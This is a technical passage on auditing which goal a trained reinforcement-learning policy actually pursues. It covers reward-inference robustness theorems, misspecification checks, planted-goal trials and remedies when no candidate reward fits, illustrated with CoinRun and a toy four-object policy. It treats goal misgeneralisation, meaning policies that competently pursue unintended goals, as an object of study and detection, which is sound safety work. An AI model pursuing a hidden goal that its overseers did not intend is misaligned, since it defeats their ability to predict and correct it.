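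Regret also changes with the environment. Suppose the policy can take either one red cross or a box of three red rings, and that the values of objects add up. The linear fit assigns 3.30 to the box and 2.20 to the cross, so an agent optimal for that fit takes the box. The real goal gives the box no value, so the regret is 100%, although the linear fit had no regret on the test pairs. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) doesn't bound performance because some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards, so no bound is possible without knowledge of the new environment.

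Regret measures loss according to the policy's own goal. Someone responsible for the policy may care about another quantity, such as damage, and should then calculate it for both the reported goal and the policy.

### When a small modelling error gives a large reward error

Some theory describes how errors in inference lead to errors in the inferred reward, but it was developed for a different case, in which the true reward is among the candidates and the analyst is wrong about how rewards lead to behaviour.

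In Skalse and Abate's framework, the analyst assumes a behavioural model f, which turns each reward into a policy, but the observed agent really follows another model g. The analyst sees the agent's policy $g(R^*)$ and returns a reward whose policy under f is the same. The core condition for f to be ε-robust to this mistake is that the returned reward is never more than ε from the true one:

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1,R_2) \le \epsilon$$

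The framework assumes finitely many states and actions and, in effect, unlimited data. The true reward must be in the space being searched, and f must be able to produce every policy that g can.

Their results are mostly negative. One concerns the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent can go from a start state to a final state either directly or through a middle state. Now suppose γx is added to the reward for entering the middle state and x is subtracted from the reward for leaving it. The changes cancel, so the agent behaves as before. But if the analyst assumes γ is 0.99 and it is really 0.98, the changes shift the value of the detour by 0.01x, which is 10 points when x is 1,000. Since x can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in γ rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The same holds for errors about where actions lead. Both results apply to the usual models of behaviour,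 including perfectly optimal agents and Boltzmann-rational ones, which choose better actions with exponentially higher probability.

Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. If f is continuous, two policies can be arbitrarily close while their rewards are at least 1 apart. The proof uses rewards close to zero. An agent that slightly likes red crosses and one that slightly dislikes them might pick a red cross 51% and 49% of the time, respectively, so they behave almost identically despite having opposite goals. Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping and contain only a slight preference. This theorem should worry an analyst less than the other two, since a misgeneralised goal is by definition one that the policy pursues competently. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that suitable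 assumptions about the true reward could rule out the counterexample.

Whether a model counts as robust also depends on how much the analyst needs to know about the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies for any agent that tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. If the analyst needs the ranking of all policies, the model can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error, even if the analyst needs only the optimal policies.

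### The more reassuring results

Hong and colleagues also start with a negative theorem. With continuous actions, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible in the space. However, the construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at exactly the actions in the data, which they argue is unlikely in practice.

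They then prove a positive result under two assumptions. The data must identify a unique true parameter θ*, and both the real and the assumed policy must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that increasing the reward for something never makes an agent that already prefers it switch to something else. If c measures the strength of this property, the inferred parameter $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

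$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where π* is the demonstrator's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits. Halving the error in the assumed model halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The assumption can fail in ordinary problems, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it does.

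The experiments agree with the positive result. In every case, small differences between the demonstrator and the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, the unknown parameter was the reward for reaching a goal, which competed with a reward of 1 for stopping at a waypoint. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated demonstrators either misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning.

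Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model that assumed near-optimal play and gradually moved it towards the imitation policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

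This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, which leaves few ways to be wrong, and the true value was always available. The shaping terms in Skalse and Abate's counterexamples, for instance, need a much larger space of rewards. The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between parameters, which they admit is a limitation.

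### What carries over to a missing goal

An analyst who trains new agents with the original code has the opposite problem. The behavioural model is about as good as it can be, but the true reward isn't in the space. Neither set of theorems covers this case. Skalse and Abate require f to produce the observed policy from some reward in the space, and no linear reward produces the four-object policy. Hong and colleagues bound the distance to a true parameter θ*, which doesn't exist here.

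Part of the positive result survives. If the assumed model is strongly log-concave and L(θ) is the average negative log-likelihood, then any candidate θ satisfies

$$\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\big(L(\theta) - L(\tilde\theta)\big)$$

Candidates that fit nearly as well as the best one must therefore be near it. This makes the answer stable, but it doesn't show how far the best candidate is from the real goal. The reassuring trend also doesn't carry over to the four-object policy. There, the simulator is already exact and the reward distance is still 0.30 on equal tests, so neither a better simulator nor more data will reduce it.

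Skalse and Abate show that small errors in the observed policy are harmless only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. This condition depends on the simulator and the tests, so it matters just as much when one of the two rewards is missing from the analyst's list. As with experimental ambiguity, the remedy is to add test pairs that separate the two rewards.

The original code contains the right discount and dynamics, so the theorems about them matter less during the inference than they do to an outside auditor who has to guess both.

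A smaller space of candidate rewards excludes more of the strange rewards that happen to fit, but it is also more likely to exclude the true one. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the space can remove their counterexamples. For example, if only one transition can carry a reward, an error in the discount does no harm. But the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

### When a near miss is good enough

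A near-miss goal can be adequate for predicting behaviour in familiar settings. If the six pairs come up equally often, the linear fit correctly predicts 72.5% of the four-object policy's choices. Someone who knew the real goal would do no better, because in half the pairs the policy is equally likely to pick either object. The linear fit is worse at predicting how often the policy picks each object. Someone who used it to decide how many red and blue rings to supply would expect the policy to take three red for every blue, but the policy would take equal numbers.

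To certify the policy's behaviour in a new setting, the analyst needs the reported goal to predict untested choices correctly. Under the logistic rule, the linear fit predicts that the policy will choose three red rings over one red cross 75% of the time, but the real figure is 5%. Collecting more choices from the original six pairs would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong prediction.

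Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards have the same optimal policies in one environment, they still do when only the starting states change. They may not when actions lead to different outcomes. Suppose that on slippery ground a move to the right ends up straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On dry ground, where every move goes straight, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

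Even the guarantee for new starting states requires every state to have been reachable in the original environment. CoinRun's original training levels never included states with the coin in a new place, so a candidate reward that matches the policy's behavior on those levels isn't guaranteed to predict its behavior when the coin is moved. If the analyst knows the environment where people will use the policy, the best option is to calculate the reward distance and regret between the leading candidates in that environment, and to test the policy in situations where those candidates imply different behavior.

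## Testing whether any candidate fits

The posterior can keep narrowing even when every candidate is wrong, so the analyst needs a separate test of whether any of them fits. One popular check on simulation-based inference can't show this because it doesn't use the observed policy.

### Expected coverage

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy et al., 2021) uses expected coverage to test whether a method's posteriors are overconfident. The same test could be applied to goal inference.

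1. Draw a candidate reward from the prior.
2. Train an agent on it and record the agent's behaviour.
3. Run the inference on this record as if the reward were unknown.
4. Find the smallest set of candidates that holds 95% of the posterior probability.
5. Note whether the set contains the reward from step 1.
6. Repeat n times and compute the share of repeats in which it did.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\theta_i \in C_{95}(x_i)\big]$$

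Here $x_i$ is the behaviour of an agent trained on $\theta_i$, $C_{95}(x_i)$ is the set from step 4, and the bracket equals 1 if the set contains $\theta_i$ and 0 otherwise. Coverage well below 95% means the posteriors are overconfident.

Hermans and colleagues tested neural methods and versions of ABC on seven problems, including a model of queues and a model of star streams. All the methods could produce overconfident posteriors, even though the data came from the simulator. Averaging the posteriors of several networks raised coverage on average. A good coverage result therefore makes one source of error, an overconfident inference method, less likely.

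But every test case comes from a candidate on the list. Suppose the list for the four-object policy contains only "red is good" and "crosses are good", and the analyst sees 100 choices from each pair of objects. An agent trained on "red is good" picks red over blue about 380 times out of 400 and crosses over rings about 200 times, so the odds in favour of red are around $19^{180}$ to one. The 95% set practically always contains the right reward, so the method passes. But when the analyst applies the same method to the observed policy, about 90% of audits end with more than 99% confidence in a wrong goal.

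Coverage is an incomplete test even of the computation. Hermans and colleagues point out that a method that always returns the prior has perfect coverage, so the analyst should also measure how much information the posterior adds to the prior. Coverage is also averaged over many records, and *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) warns that errors on different records can cancel.

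The test also takes many training runs because, as Deistler and colleagues note, each simulated case requires a separate inference. Training 200 test agents at 40 GPU-minutes each would take 133 GPU-hours, and a measured coverage of 95% would still have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. With rejection ABC, the analyst can avoid new runs by treating each trained agent in turn as the observed one and inferring its reward from the others.

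### Predictive checks

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes scientific modelling as a loop in which researchers build a model, infer its hidden quantities, and then criticise it by comparing its predictions with data. Expected coverage tests the inference, but criticising the hypothesis space itself requires a predictive check, which compares the space's predictions with the observed policy.

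1. Set some test situations aside before the inference.
2. Infer a posterior from the remaining situations.
3. Draw candidates in proportion to their posterior probability, and train a new agent on each.
4. Run the new agents in the situations set aside, and compute the chosen statistics.
5. See whether the observed policy's statistics are typical of the new agents'.

For the four-object policy, take the linear fit, which gives red and cross a weight of 1.10 each. It predicts that the policy will pick the red cross over the red ring 75% of the time, but the real figure is 95%. If $p_\theta$ is the predicted rate, $\hat p$ the observed one and n the number of choices, the gap in standard errors is

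$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_\theta}{\sqrt{p_\theta(1-p_\theta)/n}} = \frac{0.95-0.75}{\sqrt{0.75\times 0.25/100}} \approx 4.6$$

The gap is even larger between the red ring and the blue ring, at 5.8 standard errors, even though the analyst chose these weights using all six pairs. However, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors between the red cross and the blue ring, and zero between the red ring and the blue cross. An analyst who checked only those two pairs would probably accept the fit.

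### Choosing tests that the candidates can fail

Suppose the analyst has tested only the red cross against the blue ring. Any two weights that add up to 2.94 predict the observed 95% exactly. Setting some of these choices aside for a predictive check wouldn't help, because the fit would predict them perfectly too. The analyst needs other pairs, and each one puts a different condition on the weights for red and cross:

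$$\begin{aligned}
\text{red cross against blue ring:}\quad & w_r + w_c = 2.94\\
\text{red ring against blue cross:}\quad & w_r - w_c = 0\\
\text{red ring against blue ring:}\quad & w_r = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The choice between a red ring and a blue cross separates the remaining candidates well. A policy that chooses only by colour would take the red ring 95% of the time, one that chooses only by shape would take it 5% of the time, and one that weights them equally would take it half the time. The policy takes it 50% of the time, so the only remaining candidate has weights of 1.47 each on colour and shape. This candidate fits both pairs perfectly but is still wrong, because it predicts that the policy will take a red ring over a blue ring 81% of the time, and the actual rate is 50%.

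A reward with two weights can fit any two tests that put different conditions on those weights, so a misfit can't appear before the third test. In a linear space with d weights, the analyst needs more than d such tests to detect a misfit, no matter how many choices each test includes.

The amount of data the analyst needs also depends on the test. Reaching a gap of three standard errors from the linear fit takes about 27 choices between the red ring and the blue ring, but 324 between the red cross and the blue ring.

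The analyst doesn't know the policy's choice rates in advance, but can calculate what each candidate predicts. Testing the policy in situations where the leading candidates disagree will shorten the list. To test the whole list, the analyst should look for situations where the leading candidates agree but a plausible goal outside the list would lead to different behaviour. If the policy doesn't behave as the candidates predict there, that is evidence against all of them. Langosco and colleagues' permeable wall served as this kind of test in CoinRun, because an agent whose goal was to reach the wall had no reason to keep going through it.

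Which situations to try depends on how the goal might lie outside the space of candidate rewards. Changing one feature at a time, and repeating this with the other features at different settings, can reveal a combination of features that the candidates leave out. Changing the order of the choices can reveal that the goal depends on history. Longer episodes can also help, as in Shah and colleagues' tests of their shield-collecting agents.

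### Matching times but not eye movements

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski ran a predictive check in their grid world, comparing predicted and actual trip lengths on a separate set of trips. The predictions were good, but trip length was also the statistic they had fitted. Their study of real people searching a computer menu allows a harder check.

The simulated user in that study is a reinforcement-learning agent that decides where to look next. It loses a point every millisecond, gains 10,000 for selecting the right item or for giving up when the item is absent, and loses 10,000 for giving up when the item is present. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski inferred how long each eye fixation lasts, how long selecting an item takes, and how likely the user is to remember the menu's layout, fitting only the averages and spreads of the completion times. The table compares the average behaviour of the most probable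 simulated user with that of real people.

| Average | Simulated user | Real people | Used in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, item present | 980 ms | 970 ms | Yes |
| Completion time, item absent | 430 ms | 470 ms | Yes |
| Eye movements, item present | 3.1 | 2.2 | No |
| Eye movements, item absent | 1.4 | 1.9 | No |

The simulated user's times differ from real people's by 1% and 9%, but its numbers of eye movements differ by 41% and 26%. It also makes more than twice as many eye movements when the item is present as when it is absent, while real people make only about 16% more.

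Kangasrääsiö and Kaski conclude that the model reproduces the general features of the data. That is fair for completion times, but someone who wanted to know how people search would need a better model. The results are only averages, so they don't show how surprising each gap between the model and the data is. They also don't show whether the fault lies in the rewards, the model of memory or the model of eye movements.

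### Behaviour unlike anything in the simulations

A predictive check starts from a posterior, and a neural network's posterior can be badly wrong for unfamiliar behaviour. Schmitt and colleagues therefore consider such checks an indirect measure of misspecification. Their own test compares the observed data directly with the simulations. In goal inference, the steps would be:

1. Train a network to summarise the behaviour of simulated agents, with an extra penalty that pushes the summaries towards a standard bell curve.
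2. Compute summaries z for a large set of further simulated agents, and summaries $\mathring z$ for the observed policy or policies.
3. Compute the distance between the two sets.
4. Repeat step 3 many times with simulated agents in place of the observed ones, to learn how large the distance gets by chance.
5. Raise an alarm if the observed distance exceeds 95% of the distances from step 4.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. With a function k that measures how similar two summaries are, its square is

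$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') + \mathbb{E}\,k(\mathring z,\mathring z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,\mathring z)$$

Schmitt and colleagues measured the detection rate with an epidemic model of COVID-19 in Germany. They trained the network on the full model, then generated data from three versions that each lacked one component. Their false-alarm rate was 5%.

| Component missing from the data's source | One time series | Two | Five |
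|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| Observation process | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| Carrier stage of the disease | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

One observed policy corresponds to one time series, so the first column is the relevant one for most audits. The test did not flag the real German data, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. Having only one German series weakens that conclusion, because with one series the test misses an absent carrier stage 37% of the time.

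The test distinguished new digits from familiar ones in the digits experiment, where the network was trained only on the digits 0 to 4. The squared distance was 0.020 for those digits and at least 3.485 for the new ones. However, it also rose to 1.592 for familiar digits in unusual styles. A large distance may therefore mean that the policy's goal is among the candidates but rare in the prior. The analyst can check this by training more agents on the rarer candidates and repeating the test.

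It can also miss a goal outside the space. With a single observed policy, only the last term of the formula depends on that policy, so the distance measures how close its summary lies to those of the simulated agents. The network may not place unfamiliar behaviour far from them, and Schmitt and colleagues' network with only two summaries failed to do so when the data had the wrong amount of noise. Hand-picked statistics can have the same problem. For example, a test on the six choice rates would miss the policy that alternates colours, because its rates are the same as those of an agent with no preferences.

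### A goodness-of-fit test

Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, compare the data with each candidate separately, so a goal that is rare in the prior needn't raise an alarm. Their null hypothesis is that one of the sampled candidates produced the data. For each candidate $\theta_s$, they simulate a large reference set $P_s$ and a smaller record $x_s$ that is the same size as the observed record x. They then compute the distance from each record to its nearest reference set:

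$$T = \min_s d(P_s, x), \qquad T_r = \min_s d(P_s, x_r)$$

A candidate's p-value is the probability that a record simulated from that candidate would be at least as far from its nearest reference set as the observed record is from its own. The test's p-value is the largest of the candidates' p-values, so the test rejects the candidate space only if the observed distance would be surprisingly large under every candidate.

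Suppose the candidates for the four-object policy are "red is good", "crosses are good" and "all objects equal". The observed choice rates are at a Euclidean distance of about 0.78 from each candidate's reference set. Records of 100 choices per pair from agents trained on these candidates are typically only 0.08 to 0.12 from the nearest reference set, so the test rejects the list.

Tomaselli and colleagues tested the method on single numbers, with normal distributions of variance 1 as the candidates. They ran each case 50 times and tried two distances. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

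| True source of the data | Rejections, Wasserstein | Rejections, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| A normal distribution among the candidates | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| A distorted normal distribution | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| A distribution with heavier tails | 50 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

These results are good, but the problem was very simple. The proof assumes independent observations and p-values that change smoothly between neighbouring candidates. Tomaselli and colleagues use this smoothness to estimate each p-value from simulations of nearby candidates. An unordered list of rewards has no neighbours, so the analyst would have to train several agents on every reward. The null hypothesis also covers only the sampled candidates, so the test can reject a space that contains the goal if the weights are sampled too sparsely.

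A test can also reject a candidate whose misfit is small. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) notes that realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree, so enough data will reject any of them. If a policy picks the red cross in 95.5% of 20,000 choices, a candidate that predicts 95% is off by more than three standard errors. The analyst should report the size of the gap and compare it with the differences between agents trained on the same reward.

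### Differences between training seeds

The calculations so far include only the noise from a limited number of choices, not the differences between agents trained on the same reward with different random seeds. If the choice rate varies between agents with standard deviation τ around an average of p, the standard error for one agent's observed rate is

$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p)-\tau^2}{n}}$$

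Variation between training seeds can hide a misfit. With 100 choices, the gap between 75% and 95% falls from 4.6 standard errors to 1.8 if τ, the standard deviation across seeds, is 10 percentage points. Unlimited choices would raise it only to 2.0. Averaging over five policies from the original training process would give a gap of about 4.5 standard errors with unlimited choices, but only if all five have the same goal.

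The right reward can also look like a misfit. Suppose the analyst trains a single agent on it and compares 100 of that agent's choices with 100 of the observed policy's. A difference of 20 percentage points would be 3.3 standard errors if sampling the choices were the only source of noise. But if τ, the standard deviation between agents trained on the same reward, is 10 points, about one pair of agents in five would differ by at least that much, so the analyst could easily reject the right goal.

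A simple test is to train several agents on each leading candidate and rank the observed policy among them on a discrepancy statistic chosen in advance. If the candidate is right and the new agents are trained the same way as the observed policy, every rank is equally likely. With K new agents, the probability that the observed policy has the largest discrepancy is 1/(K + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs 19 agents. Training them takes about 13 GPU-hours per candidate. The analyst should reject the list only if every candidate fails.

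Nineteen agents may not be enough to show the full range, since some preferences appeared in only one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents. A policy with such a rare preference would probably fail the test even against the reward it was trained on. That failure is a false alarm if the candidate is meant to represent the reward the engineers used, but a correct result if it is meant to represent what the policy pursues.

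### A missing reward or a wrong model of training

When a predictive check fails, the list of candidates may lack the right reward, the new training runs may differ from the original one, or the inference may have returned the wrong posterior. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* points out that the check can't distinguish bad inference from a bad simulator. If the list is short, the analyst can rule out bad inference by training agents on every candidate reward and comparing each reward's agents directly with the observed policy.

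An engineer who knows the original reward can then test the model of training by training new agents on that reward in the original levels. For CoinRun, this means rewarding the coin and always placing it at the right end. If the observed policy behaves unlike these agents, something about the training is probably different, such as its length or the version of the algorithm, and a mismatch with other candidates is weak evidence about the policy's goal. If the policy resembles these agents, but not the agents trained on any candidate in levels that distinguish the candidates, the more likely explanation is that a reward is missing from the candidates. The comparison should again use where agents end up, not their skill. An outside auditor who doesn't know the original reward can't run this test.

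The pattern of errors can also help show whether the reward is wrong or only the assumed training length. Longer training might make all of an agent's preferences sharper, which under the logistic rule would multiply every value by the same number. No such number could make an agent trained on "red is good" indifferent between the red ring and the blue ring but still keen on the red cross. If the analyst tries several plausible training lengths and the same gap remains each time, the reward is probably wrong. But each extra length tried is another chance for a wrong reward to fit by accident, so if one removes the gap, the analyst should test it on new situations.

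### A planted-goal trial

These checks have different blind spots, and the analyst can measure them by hiding a known goal from the inference:

1. Choose a goal from the list and train agents on it, using levels that distinguish it from the other candidates. Confirm that the agents pursue it.
2. Remove that goal, and every equivalent candidate, from the list.
3. Run the inference on one of the agents.
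4. Record which candidate wins, its posterior probability, and which checks raise an alarm.
5. Put the goal back and repeat the inference on the same agent, to measure false alarms.
6. Repeat with other goals and other seeds.

Suppose the list for the four-object example is "red is good", "crosses are good" and "the red cross is good", and the analyst removes the last one. With 100 choices per pair and no variation between seeds, the expected results are as follows.

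| Measure | Result with the goal missing |
|---|---|
| Posterior | More than 99% confident in a wrong goal in about 90% of trials |
| Expected coverage | No alarm |
| Predictive check on the red cross against the blue ring | Alarms only at the false-alarm rate |
| Predictive check on each of the six pairs | Alarm in practically every trial |

The trial needs few extra training runs because the analyst can reuse agents. Training 20 agents for each of ten candidates takes 200 runs, or 133 GPU-hours. Each agent can then serve once as a policy whose goal is missing from the candidates and once as a control. Neural posterior estimation would require a new network for each removed goal, but no new agents.

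Schmitt and colleagues' epidemic and digit experiments are similar in that the researchers knew exactly how the data differed from the simulations. Neither experiment involved an agent's goal, so the detection rates may not carry over to tests of candidate rewards.

Even if the checks detect 20 planted goals out of 20, they could still miss up to 14% of similar goals, at 95% confidence. The analyst also had to be able to write down each planted goal, and a real missing goal may be stranger. Removing a whole family of candidates at once, such as every reward that combines two features or every reward that depends on history, is a harder and more realistic test. Because the analyst knows the true goal in each trial, they can also calculate the reward distance between that goal and the winning candidate, and find how large the distance must be before the checks reliably detect that the true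 goal is missing.

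## Responding when no candidate fits

If every candidate fails the checks, analysts can add candidates, lower their confidence in the conclusion, allow for errors in the simulator, change the statistics, or let the inference return "none of these". Only adding candidates can produce the right goal.

### Adding candidates

The pattern of errors often suggests what to add. The linear fit to the four-object policy understates red's advantage among crosses and overstates it among rings. The analyst therefore adds the product feature, red × cross, and the new fit matches all six pairs. If the candidates are sentences, the analyst can show the errors to the language model that proposes the candidates and ask for a description that would explain them.

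A good fit on those six pairs is weak evidence for the new feature, because the analyst chose the feature to fit them. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) warn that recomputing the hypothesis space from data risks overfitting to the latest observations. Suppose the analyst tries 20 irrelevant features, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. That feature would have only a 5% chance of appearing to help again on fresh choices.

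New kinds of test are even better, because they can expose a feature that improves the fit for the wrong reason. In CoinRun, only the test with the permeable wall would show that "reach the wall" was the wrong candidate to add. For the four-object policy, a new test could offer a green cross or a red square.

A larger space also takes more compute to search. If a random draw gets each weight right one time in ten, as assumed earlier, a third weight raises the compute needed per accepted candidate from 67 GPU-hours to 667. The weight estimates become less certain too. With 100 choices per pair, the standard error of the red weight rises from about 0.12 to 0.16, and the product's weight has a standard error of 0.32. The analyst now needs at least four different tests to detect a misfit, up from three.

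Kelly and colleagues recommend starting with a simple model and adding complexity only when it brings clearer insight or a better fit. Bayesian inference can partly automate this by comparing how well each space of candidate rewards predicted the data on average over its prior. A space that allows almost any behaviour does badly in this comparison. However, Kelly and colleagues caution that the comparison is unreliable when the inference uses only summary statistics that lose information, so an analyst using ABC shouldn't depend on it.

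### Reweighting agents that already exist

Tomaselli and colleagues describe a way to enlarge a model without simulating the enlarged version. They multiply the probability of each outcome x by a factor that depends on a chosen function b(x):

$$p_{\theta,\beta}(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)\,e^{\beta b(x)}}{c(\theta,\beta)}$$

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the average of $e^{\beta b(x)}$ over behaviour simulated under θ, so the analyst can estimate it from existing rollouts.

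Suppose θ is "all objects equal", and b(x) is 1 when the agent picks the red cross and 0 otherwise. Setting β to 2.94 multiplies the weight of red-cross choices by 19. In each pair with the red cross, its share of choices rises from 50% to 19/20, or 95%, and the other pairs stay at 50%. The reweighted model matches the policy exactly, with no new training runs.

The best θ is still "all objects equal", and β captures all of the policy's preferences, so an analyst who reported only θ would wrongly conclude that the policy has none. Reweighting also can't create behaviour that the existing agents never show. If none of them walks through the permeable wall, no value of β will produce an agent that does. The technique is best used to find what is missing from the candidate rewards. The analyst can then write it as a new candidate and train agents on it.

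### Lowering the confidence

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w below 1:

$$p_w(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)^{w}\,p(\theta), \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

With w = 0.1, ten independent choices count as one. Lowering w can reduce false certainty about which of two wrong candidates is correct. In the audit where chance differences gave "red is good" odds of $19^{12}$ to one over "crosses are good", w = 0.01 reduces the odds to $19^{0.12}$, or about 1.4 to one, so the posterior probability of "red is good" falls from near certainty to 59%.

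However, tempering can't recover a goal that isn't on the list. If "the red cross is good" is missing, its prior probability is zero, and it stays zero whatever the power. With even priors, the candidates also keep the same order, because tempering multiplies every log-likelihood by the same positive number. In the one-weight example, tempering widens the interval. It multiplies the curvature of the log-posterior by $w$, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{w}$.

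| Power w | Centre of the posterior | Approximate 95% interval for the weight on red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 to 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.28 to 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | −1.2 to 3.2 |

The last interval includes both 0 and 2.94, but neither value is right for all four pairs. The interval is wide only because the 400 choices are now treated as four observations.

Kelly and colleagues report that tempering may work with a genuine likelihood, but that it was ineffective or even harmful when tried with likelihoods estimated from simulations. In those attempts, tempering changed the posterior's scale but not its peak or overall shape, which were the problem.

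Tomaselli and colleagues offer a way to avoid false certainty without choosing a power. They split the data in half and use the first half to choose a provisional best candidate. They then use the second half to test whether each of the other candidates fits significantly worse, and they keep every candidate that doesn't. The test remains valid when all the candidates are wrong, because the closest one never truly fits worse than the provisional best.

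Suppose the analyst measures fit by the log-likelihood, and the gap of 12 between red choices and cross choices is spread evenly, with 6 in each half of the data. The standard deviation of the gap in one half is about 8.9, so a gap of 6 could easily arise by chance, and the analyst keeps both candidates. Keeping both summarizes the evidence much better than odds of 2 quadrillion to one, although both candidates are still wrong.

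### Allowing for errors in the simulator

An error model describes how real behaviour may differ from simulated behaviour. The version that Kelly and colleagues describe for summary statistics adds an adjustment parameter γ to each one:

$$S_j(y) = S_j(x) + \gamma_j$$

Here $S_j(y)$ is the observed value of statistic j and $S_j(x)$ is the simulated one. The analyst infers the adjustments along with θ, using a prior that puts most of its probability near zero but allows occasional large values. An adjustment stays close to its prior unless the candidates can't match its statistic, so the analyst can see where the model fails by checking which adjustments have moved.

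Kelly and colleagues tried this on the time series where synthetic likelihood had concentrated far from θ = 0, the closest value. With adjustments, the posterior moved close to zero. The adjustment for the variance also moved clearly away from its prior, correctly showing that the variance was the statistic the model couldn't match.

For the four-object policy, each choice frequency would get an adjustment. Under "all objects equal", the three pairs that include the red cross need adjustments of 45 percentage points and the others need none. Those adjustments describe the policy's goal almost completely. As with reweighting, the analyst should therefore investigate a large adjustment rather than discard it as error.

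The analyst can also learn an error model from data. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Train one network to imitate the simulator and another to infer its parameters.
2. Add an error model, which is a bell curve around each simulated result with an unknown spread.
3. Adjust the error model and the inference network together, so that the combined model makes a set of real observations more probable. The true parameters of these observations can be unknown.
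4. Fix the error model and train the inference network further on simulations with errors added.

They tested the method on a model of cancer cells and the tissue around them. To create a mismatch, they removed cells from the tumour cores in the "observed" data, imitating dead tissue that the simulator doesn't include. They scored coverage so that zero means the posteriors have the right coverage and negative values mean they are overconfident. Standard neural posterior estimation scored −0.44, while the learned error model scored −0.00 when its spread could vary with the parameters. The corrected posteriors were also wider. A simpler method with a fixed error model also scored 0.00 here, but was overconfident on two of the other three tasks.

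This method would be hard to use on one trained policy. O'Callaghan and colleagues used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations, and found that coverage was poor with very few observations. In goal inference, each simulation is a training run, so 100,000 of them at 40 GPU-minutes each would take more than seven GPU-years. The analyst can't get 10,000 observations by splitting one policy's episodes into small records, because the records would all share one goal, and the method assumes that the parameters vary from one observation to the next.

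The method also assumes that some true θ exists and keeps its meaning despite the error. That is reasonable if the new agents jump slightly better than the original policy. It is wrong if the policy's goal isn't among the candidates, and a flexible error model could then fit the goal as noise.

Bobu and colleagues use a much simpler allowance for error, a single number β that measures how closely behaviour follows a candidate. Behaviour is random at β = 0 and follows the candidate more reliably as β increases. Their robot infers β, which they call situational confidence, together with the candidate, so when no candidate explains a person's input, β is low for all of them. In their main study, 12 people physically corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup, changing either the cup's height above the table or its angle. Inferring β led to significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed when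 the corrections concerned something outside the robot's hypothesis space (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when they concerned something inside it (p = 0.9991). The method can still assign high confidence to a wrong candidate. In an earlier test, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of their movements also avoided a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was the reason.

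### Discounting statistics that no candidate can match

Another response is to stop using the statistics that the simulator can't reproduce. Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, train a network to choose the statistics, with a penalty for mismatch:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss from the inference} + \lambda \times \text{distance between simulated and observed statistics}$$

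The first term favours statistics that carry information about θ. The second penalises statistics whose observed value lies far from the simulated ones. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. If λ is very large, the network can minimise the penalty by giving every input the same statistics, and the inference then returns the prior. Huang and colleagues observed this at λ = 1,000.

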